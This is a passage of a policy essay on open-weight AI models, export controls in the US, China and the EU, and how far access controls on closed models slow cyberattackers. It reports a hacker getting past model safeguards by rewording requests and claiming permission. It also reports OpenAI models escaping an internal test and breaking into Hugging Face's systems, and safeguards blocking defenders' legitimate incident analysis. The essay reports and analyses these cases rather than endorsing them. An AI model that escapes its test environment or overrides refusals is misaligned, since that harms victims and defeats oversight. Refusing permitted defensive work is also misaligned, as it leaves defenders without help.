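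*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen among the models that qualify automatically. Llama's inclusion could be disputed because Meta attaches conditions to redistribution, but DeepSeek-R1's MIT licence leaves little room for dispute.

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a short-lived rule on the weights of closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that BIS judged the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence to "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". DeepSeek released R1 the same month. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the strongest open-weight one. Licensing an ability that anyone can download achieves little, but the exemption meant that each strong Chinese release would have freed American closed models of the same strength from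 control.

BIS could narrow the exclusion, which already has exceptions, including one for files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun. A similar exception for weights might let BIS require an American company to get a licence before posting a dangerous model, but it would not stop Moonshot from posting one from Beijing.

American export law applies to American goods and technology abroad, and to some foreign products made with American components or tools. For a model trained in China by a Chinese company, the most obvious American link is the chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the 2025 rule used this link to control the weights of advanced models that foreign labs trained on US-controlled hardware, unless the labs published them. CSIS warned that the rule gave other countries a reason to favour open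 models.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick could not repeat with Kimi K3 what he did in June, when he wrote to Anthropic. The only company he could write to is Moonshot, which is outside his authority and no longer controls the copies of the weights.

Two Chinese legal scholars wrote in June that uploading weights to a site like Hugging Face counts as publication under US law, so American regulators find it hard to stop Chinese models from spreading. Cheung and Wang (2026), who cite the scholars in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, agree that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

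An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues that export controls on open-source models would be porous and could reduce American influence. It recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing how to release it accordingly. That is sensible advice for a government whose own labs make the models, but these models come from China, so the Chinese government would have to follow it.

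### Chips

Chip export controls are the oldest of the remaining options and probably the strongest. The US Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, which makes it harder for Chinese labs to train new models. The controls do little to stop people from running models whose weights are already published, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

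Take a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which is large but no longer unusual. A common 80-gigabyte chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the run needs

10²⁵ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 290,000 days of one chip's work,

or about 3,200 chips for three months. Experiments and failed runs come on top. Holding Kimi K3's weights takes 18 chips of this kind. Customs officers and investigators have a fair chance of noticing a trade in thousands of chips, but to keep a foreign ministry from running one copy, they would have to catch a shipment that fits in a van.

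There is good evidence that the shortage of computing power hurts Chinese labs, although its size is uncertain. Cheung and Wang quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as telling investors in May that China has only 5% of America's computing power and is two years behind as a result. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, has said that the gap may not have narrowed. The four largest US technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

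Liang's two-year estimate is hard to reconcile with the lags of four to eight months that testers have measured for recent models. Labs can make up for some of the missing chips by improving their methods and copying closed models. Liang also had good reason to stress how few computers he had, because he was raising money for more. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) gives a more cautious view, that the controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead while Chinese rivals find workarounds.

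Chinese chips are one of those workarounds. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and Chinese factories can't make enough of them. Open weights help because chipmakers can use them to tune their hardware and software to run a model well. Cheung and Wang think this is one reason the Chinese government likes open releases.

Chip controls may even encourage Chinese labs to publish their weights. Webster argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that a Chinese lab with few chips struggles to serve its customers and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve those customers on their own hardware. This doesn't make chip controls a mistake, since they also slow the development of Chinese models.

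### Rented computing

A Chinese lab can get access to Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in a data centre abroad and using them remotely. For years this was a large gap in the export controls, because BIS did not count remote use as an export.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 avoids this problem by regulating the chips instead of the customer's connection. According to Morrison Foerster, advanced chips need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centre owners therefore have a reason to find out who their customers are, because their supply of chips may depend on it.

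The most concrete estimate of the effect comes from Moonshot, which expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The article relies on unnamed sources, and a company that may lose its suppliers has reasons both to exaggerate the damage and to play it down.

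A longer gap matters because an open-weight model falls further behind until its successor arrives. Suppose that a lab's models are four months behind the best closed ones on the day of release. If it releases one every six months, the lag grows to

4 + 6 = 10 months

just before the next release, and averages seven months. With a year between releases, the lag reaches

4 + 12 = 16 months

and averages ten. The true effect of a complete cut-off would probably be larger, since a lab with less computing power would also tend to release weaker models. Rival Chinese labs could fill some of the gap, but many of them rent from the same kinds of data centre.

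A complete cut-off is unlikely, though. A Chinese lab could rent computing power through a company in a third country that hides its owners, as other Chinese firms did to buy access to Claude. It could split its work among several data centres so that none supplies a "significant" amount, although training one large model across distant sites is slow and difficult. It could also use data centres with Huawei chips.

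The new rule is about who trains the next model, and it probably doesn't cover someone who only wants to run an existing one. A machine with eight of the newest chips can run Kimi K3, which is unlikely to count as significant computing power, and a hacking group outside China isn't a Chinese company. To learn who is running today's models on rented machines, the government would need something like the identity checks that BIS once proposed for cloud companies.

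The Remote Access Security Act, if Congress passes it, would let BIS regulate the rental of chips directly instead of through their supply, but BIS would still have to identify the actual renters.

### Distillation

Distillation is the cheapest way for a lab with few chips to catch up, so making it harder should weaken the next open-weight model. The closed providers do most of this themselves, but governments can help them share what they learn, sanction labs that use false accounts, or require a licence for bulk access. The Business Times lists both the chip rules and a crackdown on distillation among the threats to Chinese AI development.

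It's difficult to know how much a crackdown would slow a lab down, partly because a small amount of data can be very useful. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it exposed in February. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the three labs collected

16 million × 1,000 = 16 billion tokens.

The small research models in *Deep Ignorance* each trained on 550 billion tokens, about 34 times as many as the distilled answers contain, and leading models train on far more. Distilled answers are therefore a small supplement to a lab's training data, chosen to teach particular skills. Even if a provider blocked nine tenths of them, the rest might still be useful to the lab.

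Open weights give labs another way around a crackdown, in addition to the resellers and false accounts they already use. When a lab trains a model on good answers from Claude and publishes the weights, it passes on some of Claude's ability to every other lab. Those labs can train on the published model's answers without an account anywhere.

Action against distillation probably works best on abilities that closed services already guard, such as writing exploits. A lab that can't copy these abilities has to develop them itself, which takes computing power and people.

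### Websites and hosting companies

The US government could try to make Hugging Face, an American company, remove certain models or check who downloads them. This would mainly affect people who don't know of alternatives such as ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China.

A removal order would also affect many third parties who built on the model. By March 2026, people had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, according to US congressional commission figures cited by Cheung and Wang. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen. It is unclear whether an order against Qwen would cover all of these models, and someone would have to judge how much of the original remained in each.

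Governments would do better to regulate hosting companies, which can close customers' accounts. Requiring these companies to check their customers would make it harder for contractors and criminal groups that can't afford their own hardware to run a large model. It would not affect an intelligence service with its own servers, and some customers would move to hosts in countries without such a requirement.

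Cheung and Wang report that by July, people in Washington were discussing country-of-origin bans and labels for open-weight models. Such measures might protect American companies from hidden flaws in Chinese models or from depending on Chinese suppliers, but they wouldn't stop anyone abroad from using the models.

Restrictions can also make open-weight models more attractive. Lawfare points out that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic's models, and advertised it as something any company could download without worrying about borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen the next day, and a Japanese lab promised frontier ability "without the risk of export controls". Lawfare doesn't think the timing was a coincidence. All three developers must have been working on their models well before the order, so at most it changed when and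 how they launched them. But the order gave them an accurate sales argument, since Anthropic's customers had lost a product overnight.

### What American and European law asks of developers

No American law appears to require a developer to show the government an open-weight model before publishing it. The review under the executive order of 2 June 2026 is voluntary. An American company that plans to publish its weights has more reason to accept the review than one that keeps them private, because it can't fix the model after publication. BIS has threatened labs that ignore the order, but it could carry out that threat only before the weights are published.

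Chinese labs have no such reason to take part. Even so, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 between its launch and the release of its weights. That gap of a week or two may be the closest foreign governments will get to a pre-release review, and it leaves them time to warn people but not to stop the release.

The European Union's AI Act is binding on foreign developers as well as European ones if they put a model on the European market. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not if their models pose systemic risk.

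Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token. With about 104 billion weights active at a time, K3 would reach 10²⁵ operations after

10²⁵ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens,

and a model of its size has most likely trained on more than that.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which can end access to a hosted service but can't bring back downloaded copies. Incidents involving open-weight models are also difficult to report, because the developer usually can't see them.

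The EU has some influence over a Chinese lab that wants to sell API access in Europe, but little over one that doesn't. A lab that complied with EU rules would test its models more thoroughly and might hold back a dangerous one. Holding it back would help against state-backed users everywhere, because they would have one fewer strong model to download. But the lab would still decide whether to publish, unless its own government took that decision away from it.

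### Why Beijing lets its labs publish

China's existing AI rules mainly cover services inside the country and focus especially on political speech. Webster calls them unusually well developed for censorship and monitoring. Chinese developers also train some political restrictions into the weights before release. These measures do little to stop someone abroad from using a Chinese model to break into a mail server.

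The Chinese government could forbid the publication of model weights at any time, so Webster infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. This seems right, although senior officials may not have looked closely at the question before this summer.

Chinese officials have several reasons to like open releases. Cheap Chinese models put Chinese technology into companies around the world and compete with expensive American ones. Open releases also support China's diplomacy. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries with AI. Zhang Huibin, one of the legal scholars whom Cheung and Wang cite, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

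Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.AI, has said that the company changed its mind about closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. He thinks a Chinese company that wants American customers has to be open because those customers won't trust its API.

Cheung and Wang give a further reason, which is that a ministry, bank or army with the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. The same reason makes open weights attractive to a foreign spy. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country, but its users would still depend on one company.

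Fear of dissidents seems to matter less to Chinese officials than outsiders often assume. Webster thinks officials are confident that they could trace anyone who used AI to reach large numbers of Chinese people, because every large platform checks identities. He takes hacking more seriously. Attackers can aim a strong open-weight model at Chinese networks as easily as at American ones, and several of the attackers in the published cases had victims in China.

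In August, Webster could cite the British and American tests, which had found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking. GLM-5.3 has since made those results less reassuring. In *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, Shen (2026) quotes the researcher Mark Witzke as saying that China may make the same calculation as the United States and find such models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

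### The July talks and Xi's speech

In early July Reuters learned that China's commerce ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. According to The Straits Times' version of the story, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the talks covered both closed and open models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also considered making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. Two sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

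OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports more specifically that regulators discussed limiting foreigners' downloads of weights while still letting them use the models as a service. For users abroad, Chinese labs would have become closed providers. Companies objected, and TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators about tighter controls.

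The idea had already appeared in legal circles. In May, China's highest court held a roundtable on open-source AI at which Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic technology, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls, and the most sensitive technology would in principle stay private. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the criterion about finding flaws would cover almost every good coding model.

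On 17 July, about ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 the day before. Some observers concluded that Xi had decided in favour of openness.

Webster disagrees. He points out that Xi's first theme was openness but his second was risk and control, and that Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 government plan, before there were large language models to publish. Webster thinks Beijing wants both development and security and has not decided how to trade one off against the other. The speech alone is weak evidence for either view, but the commerce ministry's talks suggest that he was right.

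### The October draft

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern medicine and solar power (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, Announcement No. 48, 2026).

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the first part of the catalogue lists technologies that nobody may export under any circumstances, while the second lists those subject to restrictions set out in other Chinese laws. The draft would put 14 of the 40 technologies in the first part and 26 in the second.

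The ban would cover AI that generates and alters malicious code, as well as models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". Software that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities would be restricted but not banned, as would models of any size trained on "important data". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the ban would include agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

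The ministry's spokesperson explained how this would affect different ways of taking a model abroad in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of questions and answers:

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
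| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | May get an automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |
| Exports banned technology in any form | Forbidden |

The spokesperson said that with an automatic licence, a company could export almost as soon as it reported the export. The second row works much like section 734.7 in American law. The first row is the opposite of the position Lutnick took in June. Beijing would rather have foreigners use a Chinese company's servers, where the company can see what they do, than run a private copy of the model.

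The effect on a model like GLM-5.3 depends largely on how officials interpret the items on hacking, because the model's hacking skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming. If the banned item covers only specialised tools for making malware, Z.AI could still publish the next GLM with an automatic licence. If it also covers general models that can do the same job, China would be banning the release of its best open-weight models. The spokesperson said that most of the new entries have specific technical thresholds, which makes the narrow reading more likely. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes the awkward timing of the proposal, which came while anyone could download GLM-5.3.

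Public comment closed on 15 November. No final catalogue appears to have followed by early December, so the bans and licences are still proposals. However, a registration requirement took effect immediately on 16 October. Companies must now register before they export any of the listed technologies, which includes licensing them for use abroad. They have to name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price, and it's unclear how a lab that releases a model free to everyone should complete the form.

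On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The wording is odd because the announcement describes a register, not a permit. It may be loose, or it may show that officials already think a lab needs their approval to publish. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's models were already available abroad, so the practical effect is on future transfers of the technology itself.

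Moonshot was not one of the two companies named. It promised Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights for 4 November, in the middle of the comment period, and the model is now on its download page. The new regime has not stopped the release of the strongest open-weight model so far. Moonshot did cut hacking data from that model, which fits the ministries' stated concerns, though it may have had other reasons.

### Is China closing the door?

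In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), written a week after the draft, Catherine Thorbecke says she thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of open models but is not doing so. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more worried. Its October paper, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026), describes the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for such models.

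The draft's text supports Thorbecke for now, since a government that wanted to end open releases would be unlikely to offer them automatic licences. But CNAS is right that something has changed. Until October a lab could publish a model containing such technology without telling the commerce ministry. Now it has to register first, and officials who receive every registration can start refusing some without setting up a new system. The draft looks very much like the balance between openness and control that Webster, writing two months earlier, thought Beijing had yet to find.

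Labs abroad may stop publishing their strongest models for financial reasons before governments act. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites a report that some Chinese labs have begun to keep their newest weights private because they can't afford to train expensive models and give them away. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back Qwen 3 Max while publishing most of the Qwen family. Moonshot and Z.AI still publish their best work, but the strongest open-weight models would leave the market if those two companies changed their business plans.

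Other governments can try to influence Beijing's choice. The United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, along with a channel for reporting incidents, and both say they worry about AI-driven cyberattacks. Both would benefit in some ways from an agreement not to publish models above a certain level of hacking ability. But China would have to give up a commercial advantage while America kept its advantage in chips, and the two sides would have to agree on how to test for that ability.

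Even a Chinese ban would leave some adversaries with better access than others. Chinese agencies would keep their access, and everyone else would keep the models they already had, which would gradually fall behind newer ones. Beijing would decide who else got the newer models. The ministry's spokesperson promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization. A government on good terms with China might get newer weights privately, and American investigators would have little chance of detecting the transfer.

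## How much do access controls on closed models still achieve?

American labs can still deny customers access to their own closed models, whatever Beijing decides about future weights. Earlier sections used marginal risk to measure the harm that publishing a model adds, and access controls can be measured the same way. A ban sets an adversary back by the difference between what it could do with the closed model and what it can do with its best alternative.

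That difference is hard to measure. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) points out that such comparisons need an agreed baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Zhang suggests describing adversaries by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long they can wait. A strong model can make up for missing skill or staff, so a ban should most hinder adversaries who lack these and are in a hurry.

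### What each adversary loses

Access controls on closed models hinder a major power with its own labs the least. China's agencies can use GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and probably some unreleased models, and they employed skilled hackers long before any of these models existed.

Groups without access to the best closed models still lack some capabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and no published test shows an open-weight model doing so. A Chinese agency without Astra can assign more people to the work or wait some months for a Chinese model to catch up. By then, defenders may have repaired the flaws that Astra would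 have found.

A state without strong labs, such as Iran or North Korea, can download the same Chinese models but has fewer experts to make up for their weaknesses. Lacking access to Astra would hinder it most when attacking a well-defended target such as Chrome, which Epoch AI's researchers could not break into with GLM-5.3.

Such a state loses little against poorly defended targets. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren, who writes the Risky Business security newsletter, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His prompts were often vague, and Claude worked out how to carry out the attacks. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. Nobody seems to have tested that exact comparison, but Uren's view fits what AISI found about the older closed models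 and their open-weight equivalents.

Proxies and contractors need steady, cheap help more than the best possible exploit. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most criminal and quasi-state hacking groups, but that a private AI agent could help them with many tasks at once. A few operators could supervise teams of agents that break into networks and spread through them. Blocking these groups from the strongest closed model therefore takes away an ability that many of them would seldom use. They would miss the convenience of a closed service more, because without it they would have to rent machines and set up a model themselves.

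Proxies are also the most likely to get caught. The hacker in Addis Ababa edited his CV on the same server he used for his attacks, which gave investigators his name and LinkedIn profile.

### How long the head start lasted

AISI regards the capability lag as time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, trusted defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. Anthropic relied on this when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general sale on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). That month, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

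Open-weight models caught up in stages. Kimi K3, whose weights were due by 27 July, had completed the range once in ten attempts. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos at building working attacks.

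Defenders could not use all of that time to look for flaws, because installing a fix takes time too. CyberScoop reports the results of a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. The figure covers flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit. Subtracting it gives the last date on which a fix could come out and still be in place at a typical organisation when the weights arrived:

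| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights due | 27 July | 28 August |
| Days since 7 April | 111 | 143 |
| Days to install a fix | 43 | 43 |
| Days left to find the flaw and write the fix | 68 | 100 |
| Last date for the fix | 14 June | 16 July |

For small, weakly defended networks, the window closed in mid-June if one success in ten attempts counts as a match. For writing exploits, it closed in mid-July. Both dates make the defenders' position look better than it was, since half of all fixes take longer than the median. Organisations in the Verizon study fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier.

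The first weeks of Project Glasswing also showed that fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects that found 1,587 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 of them to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

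If they had continued at the same rate until GLM-5.3's weights came out 98 days later, they would have fixed

75 + (75 / 45 days) × 98 days ≈ 240

of the 530, or fewer than half. The true number could well be higher, since many of the reports probably arrived shortly before the count. But each fix still had to reach the people who use the software.

Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw. In the Firefox experiments by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3's fastest attack took 12 hours, which leaves an attacker plenty of time if the target takes 43 days to update. Before August, turning a fix into an attack usually required an expert or access to a strong closed model. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore made fixes safer to publish, and it also gave defenders more time to find flaws. Ament and colleagues now advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship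 them.

Governments had some warning that open models would soon catch up. On 4 June, Figueiredo (2026) reported that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, expected open-source models to match Mythos within months and estimated that they were perhaps five to seven months behind the leading systems. GLM-5.3 took slightly less than five months to match Mythos.

A second window opened in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If the lag is again four to seven months, a downloadable model will match Astra between January and April 2027. If that happened in mid-January, fixes for the flaws the model could exploit would have to be ready by early December. The lag could easily be longer, because past lags are a poor guide to the next one.

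### Is the delay worth having?

In June, while the export ban on Anthropic's newest models was in force, Uren called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. He argues that governments should plan for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk, and spend less effort on export bans and mandatory safeguards.

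His best evidence is how little the safeguards hindered the hacker in Addis Ababa. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker softened his wording, repeated that he had permission to test the systems, and got the help he wanted.

Withholding one model may also achieve less than its test scores suggest. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. A model's results depend heavily on its harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and keeps it working through a long task. According to Aspen Digital, the security researcher Niels Provos used a harness with two publicly sold models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to replicate findings made with Mythos.

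"Moot" was still too strong in June. Uren himself wrote that attackers could not yet ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, and a month later Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models at hacking. GLM-5.3 made his position much stronger in August, but the Astra models have since weakened it again. He is right about any ability that closed models have had for more than about half a year. For newer abilities, delaying access may still be worthwhile even if governments can't prevent it, because defenders can use the time. Safeguards have also become stricter since the models in his example, at least at OpenAI. In the company's own tests, ordinary Astra accounts got almost no help with exploits.

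Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in his April 2026 paper *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards services and machines that nobody monitors. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. He also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff used prohibited AI tools.

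This seems right for office workers, and for governments that can't train their own model. It is much less convincing for spies, who have good reason to avoid supervision whatever the rules are. Gomes accepts that some people will try to evade oversight even if they have a supervised alternative. He is also mainly concerned with restrictions on open-weight models, and the vetted access that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to their closed models is close to the supervised alternative he wants.

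Gomes proposes moving the controls into the chips. New chips would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and lose some of their abilities if they did not check in with an authority. He concedes that older chips would stay outside this system for years. Those chips can already run GLM-5.3, so his plan could affect only later models.

Others would decide model by model whether to publish the weights. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that each developer currently makes this decision alone. They want shared standards, with stricter release conditions for stronger models. In some high-stakes fields, only verified users might get the weights.

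Capability thresholds would make access controls more valuable, because a lab can't withhold an ability that anyone can download. But a threshold needs a reliable test, and Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, as saying that current tests can show a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. The labs that publish the strongest weights would also have to agree to the thresholds. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access of Mythos and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defence tools too.

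Z.AI has a point, since a small team can't defend itself with a model it isn't allowed to use. But the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down already had more reports than they could handle. They needed help checking reports and writing fixes, and a model that only finds more flaws would add to their backlog.

The case for putting resilience first starts from this backlog. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Aspen Digital applies the argument to cybersecurity. It cites a dashboard on which the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack is under one day, and criticises the US government for concentrating on model restrictions. It wants the government to provide critical infrastructure operators with AI tools and people who can check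 what the tools find.

Fixing a flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it, including those without AI, while an access control does nothing against someone who has another model. Resilience is therefore the better long-term policy, but it takes time to build, and a hospital with old equipment may not be able to replace it in five months. Access controls give the hospital a little longer, so the two policies mostly work together. They conflict when a restriction also keeps defenders from using the model.

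In biology, the delay may be too short to help much. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used. Companies and governments would need that screening in place before a dangerous model came out, because they can't issue a patch afterwards.

### What controls achieve when they don't keep people out

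A closed provider can also watch what its users do. Suppose it has a 15% chance each month of noticing a particular state-linked group. The group's chance of going unnoticed for a year is then

0.85¹² ≈ 14%.

The 15% figure is invented, but the risk of discovery builds up over a long campaign. A group that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines faces no risk of discovery by Z.AI, although its victims may still notice the attack.

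A provider can also use its records to identify who is behind an operation, as happened with the Iranian propagandists, and to discover private models that its customers run elsewhere.

If a provider refuses everything a suspicious customer asks, the customer may switch to an open-weight model, where the provider can no longer gather evidence. If the provider keeps answering harmless requests, it can watch for longer, but it also helps the customer with translation, paperwork and ordinary programming. A provider that suspects espionage probably does best to block dangerous requests at once and delay banning the customer only while it is learning something that would help victims or investigators.

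Controls also make closed models more expensive and less reliable for an adversary, who has to plan for losing its account mid-operation. Safeguards add more work. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards all failed against Claude models with safeguards on. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and better-resourced attackers would try harder.

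Being able to withdraw a model matters most just after release, when the provider may discover that the model is more dangerous than it thought. The provider can then switch the model off within hours, as Anthropic did in June. But withdrawing a model would now do little to limit access to an ability that GLM-5.3 also has.

### When the controls stop defenders

The clearest example of access controls hindering defenders is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI models escaped from an internal hacking test, broke into Hugging Face's systems and spent about two and a half days there. According to Aspen Digital, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models through commercial APIs, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers.

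Someone investigating a break-in with a model has to show it the attacker's code and commands, which can look just like a request for help with an attack. Vetted access should solve this problem for organisations that already have it, but a company can't wait for its application to be reviewed during a break-in. Keeping an open-weight model ready for emergencies is therefore sensible. Aspen Digital writes that organisations now have to plan for losing their closed models through a government order or a provider's restrictions.

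Some of these organisations may come to prefer the open-weight model for everyday work too. Aspen Digital notes that open-weight models are the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many companies' models. Low prices probably explain more of this than refusals do. Still, whenever a security team leaves a closed provider because of its refusals, the provider loses revenue and sees less of how people use AI in security work.

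Providers could reduce these drawbacks by refusing less of what open-weight models already do well. Blocking a request that GLM-5.3 would answer barely slows down a foreign intelligence service, but it can make a hospital's security team lose a night's work. Restrictions would then mainly cover newer abilities, such as breaking into a network like Zero Energy, and providers would relax them as downloadable models caught up. They would need to do this carefully, because many criminals are too lazy or unskilled to set up their own model after a refusal, and relaxing a restriction would help them more than it would help a government.
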